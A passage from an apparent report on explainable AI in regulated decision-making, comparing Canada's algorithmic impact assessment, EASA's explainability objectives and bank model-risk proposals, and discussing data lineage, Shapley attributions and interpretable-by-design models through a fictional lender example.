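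The safeguards that earn credit in the questionnaire overlap with those that the directive requires. For example, the questionnaire gives credit for a recourse process, and the directive requires departments to tell people about their recourse options at every level. A department has to complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. The first assessment asks about plans, such as whether the system will be able to produce reasons for its decisions, so a department can earn the deduction for safeguards it hasn't built yet. If it then builds more safeguards than it had planned, its second assessment may cross the 80% line and produce a lower level. Under the guide, a new assessment with updated information can change the level, but added safeguards can't lower it without one.

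The 80% threshold also makes the deduction all or nothing. A department gets the full deduction with 62 mitigation points and none with 61. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officers prioritise claims, completed under an older version of the tool, record a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which left the current score at 30.

A department could probably get the deduction without being able to explain its decisions. Two of the mitigation questions are about explanations: whether the audit trail captures information that can help generate one, and whether the system can produce reasons when required. A department can lose 15 points and still qualify, and the average mitigation question is worth less than two, so it could answer no to both unless they are worth unusually many points. It would then have a Level II system that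 couldn't meet the Level II explanation requirement unless officers wrote the reasons themselves.

Because the method adds all the points together, a simple project with clean data can also offset severe consequences for the people affected. A system with the maximum 60 points across the impact and decision areas, and none elsewhere, would score 35.5% and fall in Level II, where it could make decisions without a person. No real system would score like this, since one that makes irreversible decisions about people almost certainly uses their personal data, which adds points. An organisation that borrows the Canadian method could prevent this offsetting by setting a minimum level, for example by placing any system whose decisions are irreversible in Level III or above, whatever its total.

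### Two scales in aviation

EASA separates some of the considerations that Canada adds together. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the second issue of a concept paper, contains 19 explainability objectives (EXP-01 to EXP-19) that apply to the company seeking approval for a system.

| Objectives | Main users of the explanation | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
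| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Developers, certification staff, investigators | Identify who needs explanations apart from the operators, what they need, and which methods will provide it |
| EXP-04 to EXP-07 | Developers and operators | Have the system indicate its confidence in its outputs, and monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Investigators and safety staff | Record the results of that monitoring and the other data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
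| EXP-10 to EXP-16 | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators | Decide which outputs need explaining, and in what form, how much detail and when |
| EXP-17 to EXP-19 | Operators | Ensure that the explanations are valid, train operators to respond to the monitoring, and warn them of unsafe conditions |

The amount of explanation developers need depends mainly on safety criticality, meaning how bad the consequences of a failure would be. Aviation engineers already assign assurance levels to ordinary software on this basis. A system whose failure could contribute to a crash needs much stronger evidence about how it works than one whose failure would only add to a controller's workload.

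How much explanation operators need depends mainly on what they do. EASA's Level 1 covers systems that assist a person by improving what they perceive or supporting a choice. At Level 2, the person and the system work as a team, and the system may take some decisions and actions itself. These levels describe how work is divided, whereas Canada's rank harm. A camera system that outlines the runway for a pilot may need little explanation because the pilot can look out of the window. If a system recommends diverting to another airport, the pilot needs to know whether the reason is weather, fuel or runway length before deciding whether to accept.

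The two scales can differ for the same system. Suppose a system adjusts an engine control many times a second, with no pilot involved in individual adjustments. It could be highly critical and need extensive explanation for engineers, while the pilot needs only a clear warning when it leaves its safe limits. Tying both kinds of explanation to a single risk score would tend to increase them together, and might fill the pilot's display with information the pilot has no time to read. EASA asks companies to consider time pressure when deciding when an explanation should appear, so a more dangerous situation may call for a shorter explanation.

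EASA's data-recording rules go further than the AI Act's logging article. The company must provide the means to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the operator. EASA distinguishes two uses for these records. Safety staff who monitor routine operations need data from many flights to see trends, while accident investigators need a detailed sequence of events for one flight, including what the system displayed and what the pilot did next. In lending, the equivalent would be to keep the application, its score, the reasons the loan officer saw on the screen, and whether the officer followed the recommendation.

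These objectives are still changing. EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 as a step from guidance towards formal specifications, and proposed a third issue of the concept paper in 2026. The numbers above come from the second issue, so a company preparing an application should check them against the later texts.

### Banks and the problem of opaque models

Banks already rate their models by risk and examine the riskier ones more closely. The ratings usually reflect how much depends on a model, which US guidance calls materiality, and how complex the model is. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that an AI model's opacity raises its risk rating, and that a higher rating increases the demand for explanation. Banks therefore face the strictest explanation requirements for the models that are hardest to explain.

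Canada's questionnaire contains a weak form of the same loop. Answering yes to the question about whether a system is difficult to explain can only raise the score. But above Level II, the extra duties mostly concern human decisions, review and approval, which a department can meet with an opaque model. A bank whose rules require more explanation at each step, by contrast, has to use a simpler model, apply a post hoc method whose fidelity may be poor, or break its own rules.

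Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors grade explainability standards by a model's use and complexity. A chatbot that tells customers when branches open wouldn't need to meet the same standard as a model that sets how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. They would also let supervisors waive part of the standard for an opaque model that performs better, if the bank assesses the risks properly and has adequate safeguards.

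The waivers would be limited, particularly for capital, where supervisors could restrict complex models to certain types of risk and exposure or impose an output floor. Suppose the standard formula requires a bank to hold €100 million against a group of loans, and the floor is 80%. If the bank's opaque model produces a figure of €60 million, the bank still has to hold €80 million. The floor limits how far an error in the model can lower the capital requirement, even though the model remains just as hard to understand.

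The case for waivers is that requiring an explanation can cause harm. If an opaque model identifies fraud or likely defaults more accurately, a bank that rejects it will make more mistakes, and some of these will harm customers. Existing controls may also catch the model's errors even if nobody understands how it works. For instance, a bank can unblock a card payment within minutes if the customer confirms it.

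But a bank has to measure "better performance" on past data, and one of the main reasons to understand a model is to predict how it will behave when conditions change. An opaque model could beat a readable one on five years of steady growth because it relies on a pattern that disappears in a recession. The bank could then use a misleading performance record to justify a waiver. A supervisor could reduce this risk by requiring the comparison to include a downturn, and by giving each waiver an expiry date so that the bank has to make its case again. Banks may also compare the opaque model with a readable one that nobody tried very hard to improve, so the validator should have a say in choosing the readable model.

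A waiver from a bank supervisor wouldn't remove a customer's legal rights. A European bank might have permission to use an opaque model in risk management and still have to explain an automated refusal to the applicant under the GDPR.

### What each scheme scales by

| Scheme | What puts a system in a higher class | What increases with the class |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Total points for impact, data, project, system, decision and algorithm | Individual reasons from Level II; then human decisions, expert review, training and seniority of approval |
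| EASA's guidance | For developers, safety criticality; for operators, the human's role | Explainability for each group separately |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' proposal | The model's use and complexity | The explainability standard, subject to limited waivers |

Of these measures, complexity is the most doubtful reason to require more explanation. A complex model can behave in more unexpected ways, so validators have good reason to examine it more closely. But applicants need an explanation just as much whether the lender used a three-line scorecard or a neural network. If lenders must explain more to applicants when the model is complex, those refused using a simple model get worse explanations for no good reason. Letting lenders explain less because a complex model is hard to explain gives them a reason to choose opaque models.

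The human's role is a useful measure of how much explanation operators need, but it can't be the only measure. If the fictional lender removed its loan officer and let the model refuse people automatically, no operator would need an explanation, but the applicant's need for one would probably increase. EASA's scheme offers little help here, because passengers don't ordinarily contest the decisions of an aircraft's systems. Canada's explanation duties are mainly for the person affected, and they include much less about what an officer should see on the screen.

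The lender could combine them by setting a separate level for each recipient:

- For applicants, the level depends on what the decision does to them and how easily they can reverse it.
- For loan officers, it depends on whether they merely see the score, choose whether to follow it, or step in only when something goes wrong.
- For validators, it depends on the possible losses and unfairness across all applicants, and on the model's complexity.

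Under this arrangement, the email router would be at the lowest level on all three. A model that sets the lender's overall reserves would need a high level of explanation for validators and none for applicants, because there are no applicants to answer. Setting levels this way takes more work than assigning a single score, but it gives each requirement a reason that somebody can check.

### Models without a fixed use

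All three schemes depend on knowing what a system is for, which is a problem with general-purpose models because the same model can summarise a letter and rank job candidates. The provider can't assign one risk class that fits both uses, since requirements strict enough for ranking candidates would be far too strict for summarising a letter.

Risk classes are usually assigned to the use of a model, not to the model itself. Canada's directive, for example, applies to a system because of its role in an administrative decision. It covers even systems that only assist an official's judgement, so a department can't avoid the assessment by having an officer sign what a language model drafted. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rates a prototype AI assistant at Level II for clearing a backlog of pay cases at PSPC, the federal department for public services and procurement. The same assistant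 would need a new score if it were used for another job.

This works well if someone decides on each new use, but less well when staff gradually start using a tool for other things. For example, an organisation may give all its staff a general assistant for drafting emails, and a loan officer then starts pasting in applications and asking which look risky. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to update their assessments when a system's functionality or scope changes, but in this case the software hasn't changed and nobody has announced a new scope. A department would have to look for such uses, perhaps by sampling the assistant's logs, or block them. It could also bar staff by default from using the assistant for any decision about a person until someone has classified that use.

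Classifying a use by risk doesn't make the model easier to explain. If ranking job candidates falls into a class that requires accurate individual reasons, and no available method can provide them for that model, the organisation shouldn't use the model to rank candidates without a waiver. This is a sensible restriction, and it requires classifying each use, because a class attached to the model as a whole could not single out candidate ranking.

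### Reasons to score low

The people who complete a risk assessment often want the project to go ahead. In Canada, departments score their own projects, and a lower level means fewer duties and a less senior approver. Many answers also depend on judgement, such as whether the effect on people's economic interests is "moderate" or "high".

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about. For the risk questions, it can understate the risk, because a team that hasn't investigated how long the consequences of a refusal last would record the least serious answer. The 2025 questionnaire offers "unsure" as an answer to some questions, including whether the training data contain biases that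 could lead to discrimination, and asks the department to explain. A simple improvement would be to give unknown risks the highest score until the team has investigated them, which would also give the team a reason to investigate.

Publication is the main safeguard against low scoring. Departments have to publish their final results, so journalists, researchers and the people affected can dispute them, and they must be ready to provide evidence for their answers on request. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also recommends that people from several disciplines complete the assessment together. In its 2024 draft, it proposed that the responsible senior official approve the assessment as well as publish it, and that the expert reviewers examine the assessment along with the system.

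Level I systems don't need expert review, so if a department wrongly scores its system at 24%, no outside expert has to check the score. Reviewing every assessment would be expensive, but a central team could review a random sample of Level I systems, plus every system just below a boundary. In the Canadian scheme, the second group would include the invented loan system, at 48.3%, and any other system that the deduction moves to a lower level. Systems that drop from Level III to Level II this way have raw scores from about 86 to 99.

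A fixed list of uses, like the AI Act's, is harder to manipulate because there is no score to adjust. But disputes shift to whether a system is on the list, and the list can't distinguish a €200 overdraft from a mortgage. A private company might do best to combine a list that sets a minimum class for uses such as lending and hiring with a questionnaire that can raise the class but not lower it.

### Disclosure is not understanding

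A department can satisfy the Canadian explanation requirement by giving out the right documents. The levels determine who gets an explanation and what it must contain. The draft requires plain language and a "clear and client-focused description", but it includes no test of whether people understand the description or whether the stated factors are the ones the model used. Similarly, a department can answer yes to the questionnaire item on whether the system can produce reasons, even if those reasons are wrong.

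The other schemes are only partly better. EASA's objectives include valid explanations that recipients can use to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. These are the right requirements, but a company still has to choose a test and a pass mark. Similarly, under Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' proposal, a supervisor could set a high standard for a capital model and the bank could meet it by writing a longer report.

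Measuring disclosure is defensible, partly because it is quick. An auditor can check in a few minutes whether a refusal letter contains reasons, but finding out whether applicants understand them takes a study, and results may vary with the applicants' education and first language. People also can't understand or dispute an explanation they never receive. For a low-risk system, checking that the document exists and appears accurate may be all that is worth paying for.

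This defence doesn't hold for the higher classes, because an organisation that already pays for expert review and senior approval can afford to test its explanations. The fictional lender could make such a test a condition of approving any model in its top class. Thirty people who don't work in lending would read sample refusal letters and say which change would have altered each decision. This would complement the validator's quarterly check that the letters match the model. Once the model was in use, complaints and overrides would give the lender more evidence. Canada's 2024 draft would require departments to document both and use them to correct problems. If several appeals showed that people had misread the reasons they were given, the letters would probably need rewriting.

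## How can data pipelines support explanation?

Rewriting a refusal letter helps only if the reader can understand the inputs it mentions. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan refusal attributed to the applicant's low "income" and "character". Most people know what income is, but "character" could be a credit agency's rating, a branch manager's note or almost anything else. Making an attribution method such as SHAP more accurate wouldn't help, because it would still assign its score to "character".

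A model's inputs come from a data pipeline, the series of steps that turns source records, such as payment histories, into numbers the model can use.

### Choosing inputs that people understand

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argued that models are "only as interpretable as their features", meaning their inputs. Some of their evidence came from social workers who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The social workers used a risk score from a linear model with over 400 inputs. People usually consider linear models easy to read, but the social workers were confused, mostly by inputs with names such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" rather than by the model or the type of explanation.

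Zytek and colleagues broke "interpretable" down into more specific properties. The examples below apply them to the fictional lender.

| Property | What it means | An input without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Its name uses words or codes that people know | "x12" |
| Human-worded | Its name is how people would naturally put it | "Self-employed is FALSE" |
| Understandable | It is a real quantity that people can reason about | The logarithm of income |
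| Meaningful | People can see why it might relate to the outcome | Number of letters in the employer's name |
| Trackable | Someone can link it to the source records | An average balance with no account attached |
| Simulatable | Someone can recompute it from those records | "Spending trend", with no formula |

If a model works better with the logarithm of income, the lender can still use it and convert the value back to pounds before writing the letter. Zytek and colleagues point out that common software libraries had plenty of tools for preparing data for a model but often lacked ones for reversing the process.

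They also reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found only one that measured interpretability directly by asking users. Rossberg and colleagues have since developed two questionnaires to do this, one for numerical inputs and one for categorical inputs, using responses from 1,440 people. An organisation can give these questionnaires to its intended audience before it builds a model. The questionnaires measure how well people feel they understand an input, which may differ from how well they actually understand it.

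Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) then used these scores to choose model inputs in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They used two datasets, one for predicting which customers would leave a telecoms company and one for predicting who smokes. For each, they trained one model on the five most informative inputs and another on the five that people found easiest to understand from a longer list of informative ones. The models with the more understandable inputs were only slightly less accurate. Participants comparing explanations side by side preferred those with understandable inputs more often than chance would predict, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when they rated explanations individually.

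Both measures are opinions, so the study is weak evidence that people understood the decisions better. It is better evidence that the change sacrifices little predictive accuracy. If two inputs predict default almost equally well, the lender might as well use the one that applicants understand.

### Tracing an input to its source

Data lineage is the record of where a value came from and what happened to it on the way. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend the idea past the model's output to the decision, the action and its effects. For one of the lender's inputs, the part before the model might look like this:

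| Step | Value for one applicant | What the lender records |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | 24 monthly payment statuses, three of them late | Supplier, record number and date received |
| Counting | 3 missed payments | Definition of "missed" (at least 30 days late) and version of the code |
| Scaling | 1.83 | The average (0.8) and standard deviation (1.2) |

An applicant's three missed payments reach the model as 1.83, which is (3 − 0.8) ÷ 1.2. The letter to the applicant should mention the three missed payments, and a validator should be able to trace 1.83 back to the three months in which they were missed. If one of those months is wrong, the applicant then knows what to dispute and with whom.

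Filling in missing values can make explanations misleading. Suppose the lender fills in the average of 0.8 missed payments for people with no credit history. Most successful applicants have no missed payments, so 0.8 looks bad by comparison, and someone who has never borrowed could receive a letter citing missed payments. If the pipeline marks the value as filled in, the lender can give the real reason, that it has no payment history for this person. Satellite operators who worked with Zytek and colleagues asked for this kind of mark.

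The lineage record also has to cover how the explanation method represents each input. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) left a model unchanged but grouped people's ages into 12 equal ranges before running SHAP. For one person, age dropped from the most important input to the fifth. Choices like this moved age by as many as 20 places in the ranking. A validator who recomputes the reasons in a letter without knowing the age ranges could get different ones even if nobody has made a mistake.

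### Documenting datasets and labelling concepts

Lineage covers individual values, but the dataset as a whole also needs a description. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", which record why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and what it is unsuitable for. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires similar information about training data, including its origin and how it was selected and labelled. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, lists versioning, traceability and labelling among the considerations for the data stage in its AI life cycle chart.

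For the lender, the most important entry may be the one recording which applicants are missing from the data. The lender only knows whether people repaid if it lent to them, so its training data contain no outcomes for those it refused. If an applicant is unlike any past borrower, an explanation may perfectly match how the model made its prediction, even though the model had no data on similar borrowers to support it.

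Sometimes the concept people want to use isn't in any source record. Zytek and colleagues describe online courses where experts combined hours of video watched and homework attempts into "participation". A lender might want to use "stable income". It could define this with a formula, which is easy to check but may misclassify seasonal workers, or it could have people label a sample of files and train a model to recognise it. Some models predict concepts like these first and base their output on them, so a badly labelled concept leads directly to a bad explanation.

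The lender can test the labels before using them. Suppose two reviewers label 200 files and agree on 170, or 85%. If each calls 70% of the files stable, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their agreement is 27 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 42, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Reading the 30 disagreements can show where the definition is unclear. If most of them involve seasonal workers, the definition probably needs a sentence about seasonal work. Even if agreement is high, the definition could still be poor, because agreement shows only that the reviewers apply it consistently.

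### When the same fact enters twice

Even clear, well-documented inputs can produce misleading reasons if they overlap. Suppose the fictional lender starts buying a second credit report, and missed payments enter the data twice under different names. The two columns are identical, and the retrained model gives every applicant the same prediction as before. For the applicant with a predicted risk of 30%, the Shapley values (each input's average contribution over every order) change as follows:

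| Input | Entered once | Entered twice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 11.17 | 5.33 |
| Missed payments, second copy | – | 5.33 |
| Debt ratio | 6.67 | 7.00 |
| Income | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

In each order, whichever copy of the missed-payments data comes first gets all the credit and the other gets none, so on average the two share it equally. Debt ratio then becomes the top-ranked reason. The applicant might concentrate on paying down debt when missed payments matter more, and a letter limited to four reasons could list the same fact twice.

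Adding the copies together doesn't quite solve the problem, since 5.33 + 5.33 is 10.67 after rounding, not 11.17. With two copies, one is more likely to come early in the order, and missed payments add less to this prediction when they come first (10 points) than last (13 points). The missing half point goes to the other inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derived general formulas for this effect in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

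The table assumes that the value of one copy determines the value of the other. Some SHAP software fills in each unknown input without regard to the known ones, so it would run the model on applications with three missed payments in one column and none in the other. The training data contains no such applications, so the attributions then depend on how the model handles impossible data. If the model used only one of the columns, that column would keep the full 11.17 and the other would get zero. A lender therefore has to record which version of the method it uses.

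Exact copies are easy to find, but many inputs overlap only partly, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, a global ranking of inputs by importance can't be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete at the same time. Two training runs on the same data can produce equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one input above the other, and if it is also stable, it has to use the same order for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

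Their solution is to train at least 25 models, average each input's importance across them, and report a tie where the inputs can't be separated. This suits a validator who wants to know what the lender's training process usually produces. It suits refusal letters less well, because the lender used one model to refuse the applicant, and the average may not describe that model.

### Removing and grouping inputs

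Deleting an input that exactly copies another doesn't affect predictions, but deleting a partial copy can make them worse. As a compromise, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) recommends checking the 25 inputs that SHAP ranks highest and removing the lower-ranked one from each correlated pair, unless that input is in the top ten.

The paper kept the top ten inputs because dropping any of them often reduced performance. As a result, the inputs most likely to appear in a refusal letter still overlap.

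The lender can instead group overlapping inputs before it calculates the attributions. If both copies of missed payments count as one input, the attributions return to their original values of 11.17, 6.67 and 2.17. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, developed this approach for models with many inputs. Each input removed halves the number of combinations to calculate, so putting 50 inputs into five groups reduces the work by a factor of more than ten trillion. Grouping can also reveal hidden reasons. As *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out, a set of correlated inputs may belong in the top ten even if none of them gets there individually.

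Grouping inputs loses detail. "Credit history" is a vaguer reason than "three missed payments", and US lenders must give specific reasons. One way to keep the detail is to use the Owen value, which *Dimensions of Power* (2026) illustrates with a fraud-detection example. It divides the attribution among groups first and then within each group, so each copy of missed payments would get 5.58 and the group total would stay at 11.17. The letter could rank the groups and name the most important input in each.

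Somebody still has to choose the feature groups, and Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for doing so. A lender that grouped income, savings and job history together could move them up the list of reasons. The lender should choose the groups before seeing any results, and a validator should check whether a different reasonable grouping would change the first reason listed.

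### Tracing an output to training examples

Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that shaped an output, whereas feature attribution looks at the inputs for the current case. The lender might use training-data attribution to find which old loans led its model to penalise missed payments so heavily.

The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see how the output changes. This is practical for a small credit model. If retraining takes a minute, the lender can test 500 loans in a little over eight hours. It can also remove a whole batch at once, such as loans from an acquired company that defined default differently. Retraining a large language model once per training example is infeasible.

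Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence = g(output) · H⁻¹ g(example)

Here g is a gradient, which describes how the model's error on an output or example changes as its parameters (internal numbers) change. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training error. If the two gradients point in similar directions after correcting for this curvature, learning from the example probably made the output more likely. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

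In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on small language models. They trained one model on a full set of texts and another without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the first model got right, they checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set. At best, 86% of these sentences did so for one grammatical pattern, 30% for another, and 35% for facts. Some of the others were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The experiments took 1,730 hours of processor time, including failed runs, on models far smaller than current commercial ones.

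Tracing a fact to the training documents that taught it is harder when many documents repeat it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A plain word search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

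Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way standard methods average scores over every word in a document, when only a few words carry the fact. The usual error measure also gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently, which are often the ones that matter. Changing the error measure and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate benchmark, they removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the facts fell by 46% when the ranking used both changes, compared with 30% without them.

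These improvements make the methods more useful for investigating a problem, but an organisation should confirm important findings by retraining the model where it can. It should also choose the method in advance, since *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Training examples would rarely belong in a refusal letter, because they are records of other customers' loans.

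### Automatic checks and human judgement

A pipeline can run many of these checks each time the data change, and stop a training run if a check fails. For most of these checks, a person still has to answer a related question.

| Automatic check | Question for a person |
|---|---|
| Every input has a plain name, a unit, a source and an owner | Do applicants understand the name as the lender intends? |
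| Recomputing a sample from source records gives the same inputs | Is the definition of a missed payment reasonable? |
| Every filled-in value carries a mark | What should the letter say when a value is missing? |
| No ungrouped inputs overlap beyond a set limit | Should the lender remove, group or keep them? |
| Reviewers' concept labels agree above a set level | Does the definition capture the right idea? |

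The overlap check should test whether each input can be predicted from all the others, because comparing inputs in pairs can miss redundancy. For example, total monthly outgoings may be only moderately correlated with rent, loan payments and living costs, even though those three add up to it exactly. An input that the others predict exactly adds nothing once they are known, but *MinShap* (2026) shows that it can still receive a positive Shapley value and so appear as a reason in the explanation.

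Automatic checks can't establish whether an input makes sense. In the child-welfare project, an explanation showed that missing dates of birth for two parents significantly reduced the predicted risk. One expert who read it objected that they couldn't imagine how a missing date of birth would protect a child. Yet that input could pass every check in the table, because it could have a readable name, a complete lineage and a real correlation with the outcome.

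## Should the model be interpretable by design or explained afterwards?

In the mid-1990s, US researchers studying pneumonia found that a pattern in the data can be real and still be dangerous to act on. They wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

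The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that they made this decision because a less accurate model had learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. People could read that model's rules, so the team noticed this one and asked the project's doctors about it. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

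The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could correct them for asthma, for example by leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

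The fictional lender could have the same problem. If it lent to people with a past bankruptcy only when they had a guarantor, those borrowers may have repaid unusually well, and a model could learn that bankruptcy lowers the risk of default.

### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), makes the best-known argument for using interpretable-by-design models when decisions seriously affect people. Part of her argument is that a post hoc explanation can't have perfect fidelity to an opaque model, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model 10% of the time.

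This is a strong argument against methods such as LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one. It is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the application that would have led to a different decision. Such an explanation can correctly answer the applicant's question without fully describing the model, and the lender can confirm the answer by rerunning the model on the changed application.

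Rudin also argues that opaque models rarely improve accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers improved the results significantly by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and reprocessing it. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out this benefit. But once developers have used a readable model to find the errors, they can also train an opaque model on the corrected data.

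Complicated models are easier to misuse, too. US courts have used a commercial tool called COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person to predict whether they will reoffend. If staff mistype 1% of these, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their file, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

### Additive models

The generalised additive model that Caruana and colleagues used can include a few pairs of inputs as well as a curve for each single input:

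log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted probability, β₀ is a starting value, and each f converts an input, or a pair of inputs, into a number. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. If the fictional lender used a model like this without pairs, it might calculate the 30% risk for the refused applicant as follows:

| Part of the sum | This applicant | The same applicant with no missed payments |
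|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Debt ratio | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Missed payments | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Income | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Total log-odds | −0.85 | −1.85 |
| Predicted risk | 30% | 14% |

The lender can read the reasons directly from the model and work out by addition that a clean record would have brought the applicant's risk below the 20% cut-off. However, log-odds are harder to interpret than percentage points, because the effect of the same increase depends on the starting risk. Adding 0.80 raises a 10% risk to about 20%, but a 50% risk to 69%.

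The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern additive model from Microsoft Research. It starts with a flat curve for each input. The algorithm takes one input, such as the debt ratio, and fits a very small decision tree that uses only this input to predict the model's remaining errors. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to the debt-ratio curve, moves on to the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Because each tree uses one input, all the debt-ratio trees add up to a single curve. The algorithm repeats this process on random samples of the data and averages the curves. The differences between samples show where a curve is uncertain. Finally, the algorithm adds the pairs of inputs that best explain the remaining errors, and people can view each pair's effect as a heat map.

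Caruana and colleagues used a forerunner of the EBM on data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque model that averages many decision trees. It also learned to treat asthma as lowering the risk. The researchers could correct this by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The curves also showed that the model treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, which the original project had missed.

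The correction still requires medical judgement. The data contain too few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care to show how much asthma should raise the risk. Test accuracy is not a reliable guide either, because the test patients received the same care, so a corrected model may well score worse on them. Deleting asthma from the inputs and retraining could also fail, because the model might learn the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing.

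Whether the asthma curve is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care.

Additive models can also become too long to read. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues trained one with more than 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as the best opaque model, with an AUC of 0.783, but nobody is likely to check 4,000 curves. Its local explanations were still usable, because a doctor could see the few terms that mattered most for one patient. In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, Buckmann and Potjagailo discuss a compromise called a block-additive model, which groups related inputs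 and gives each group its own part of the sum.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. Rudin's example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict arrest.
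- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises this sum:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if this reduces the error by at least one percentage point. It would leave out a fourth rule that cut the error from 34% to 33.5%. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses mathematical results to eliminate most of them. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

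The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. This is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about opaque models, because COMPAS is closed rather than opaque. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if the company published it. The list also shows that a readable model isn't necessarily fair. Its first rule depends on a person's sex, which many people would reject, although they can at least see the rule.

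### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint allows a model's prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. With this constraint, the fictional lender's model could never predict a lower risk because of an additional missed payment if everything else stayed the same.

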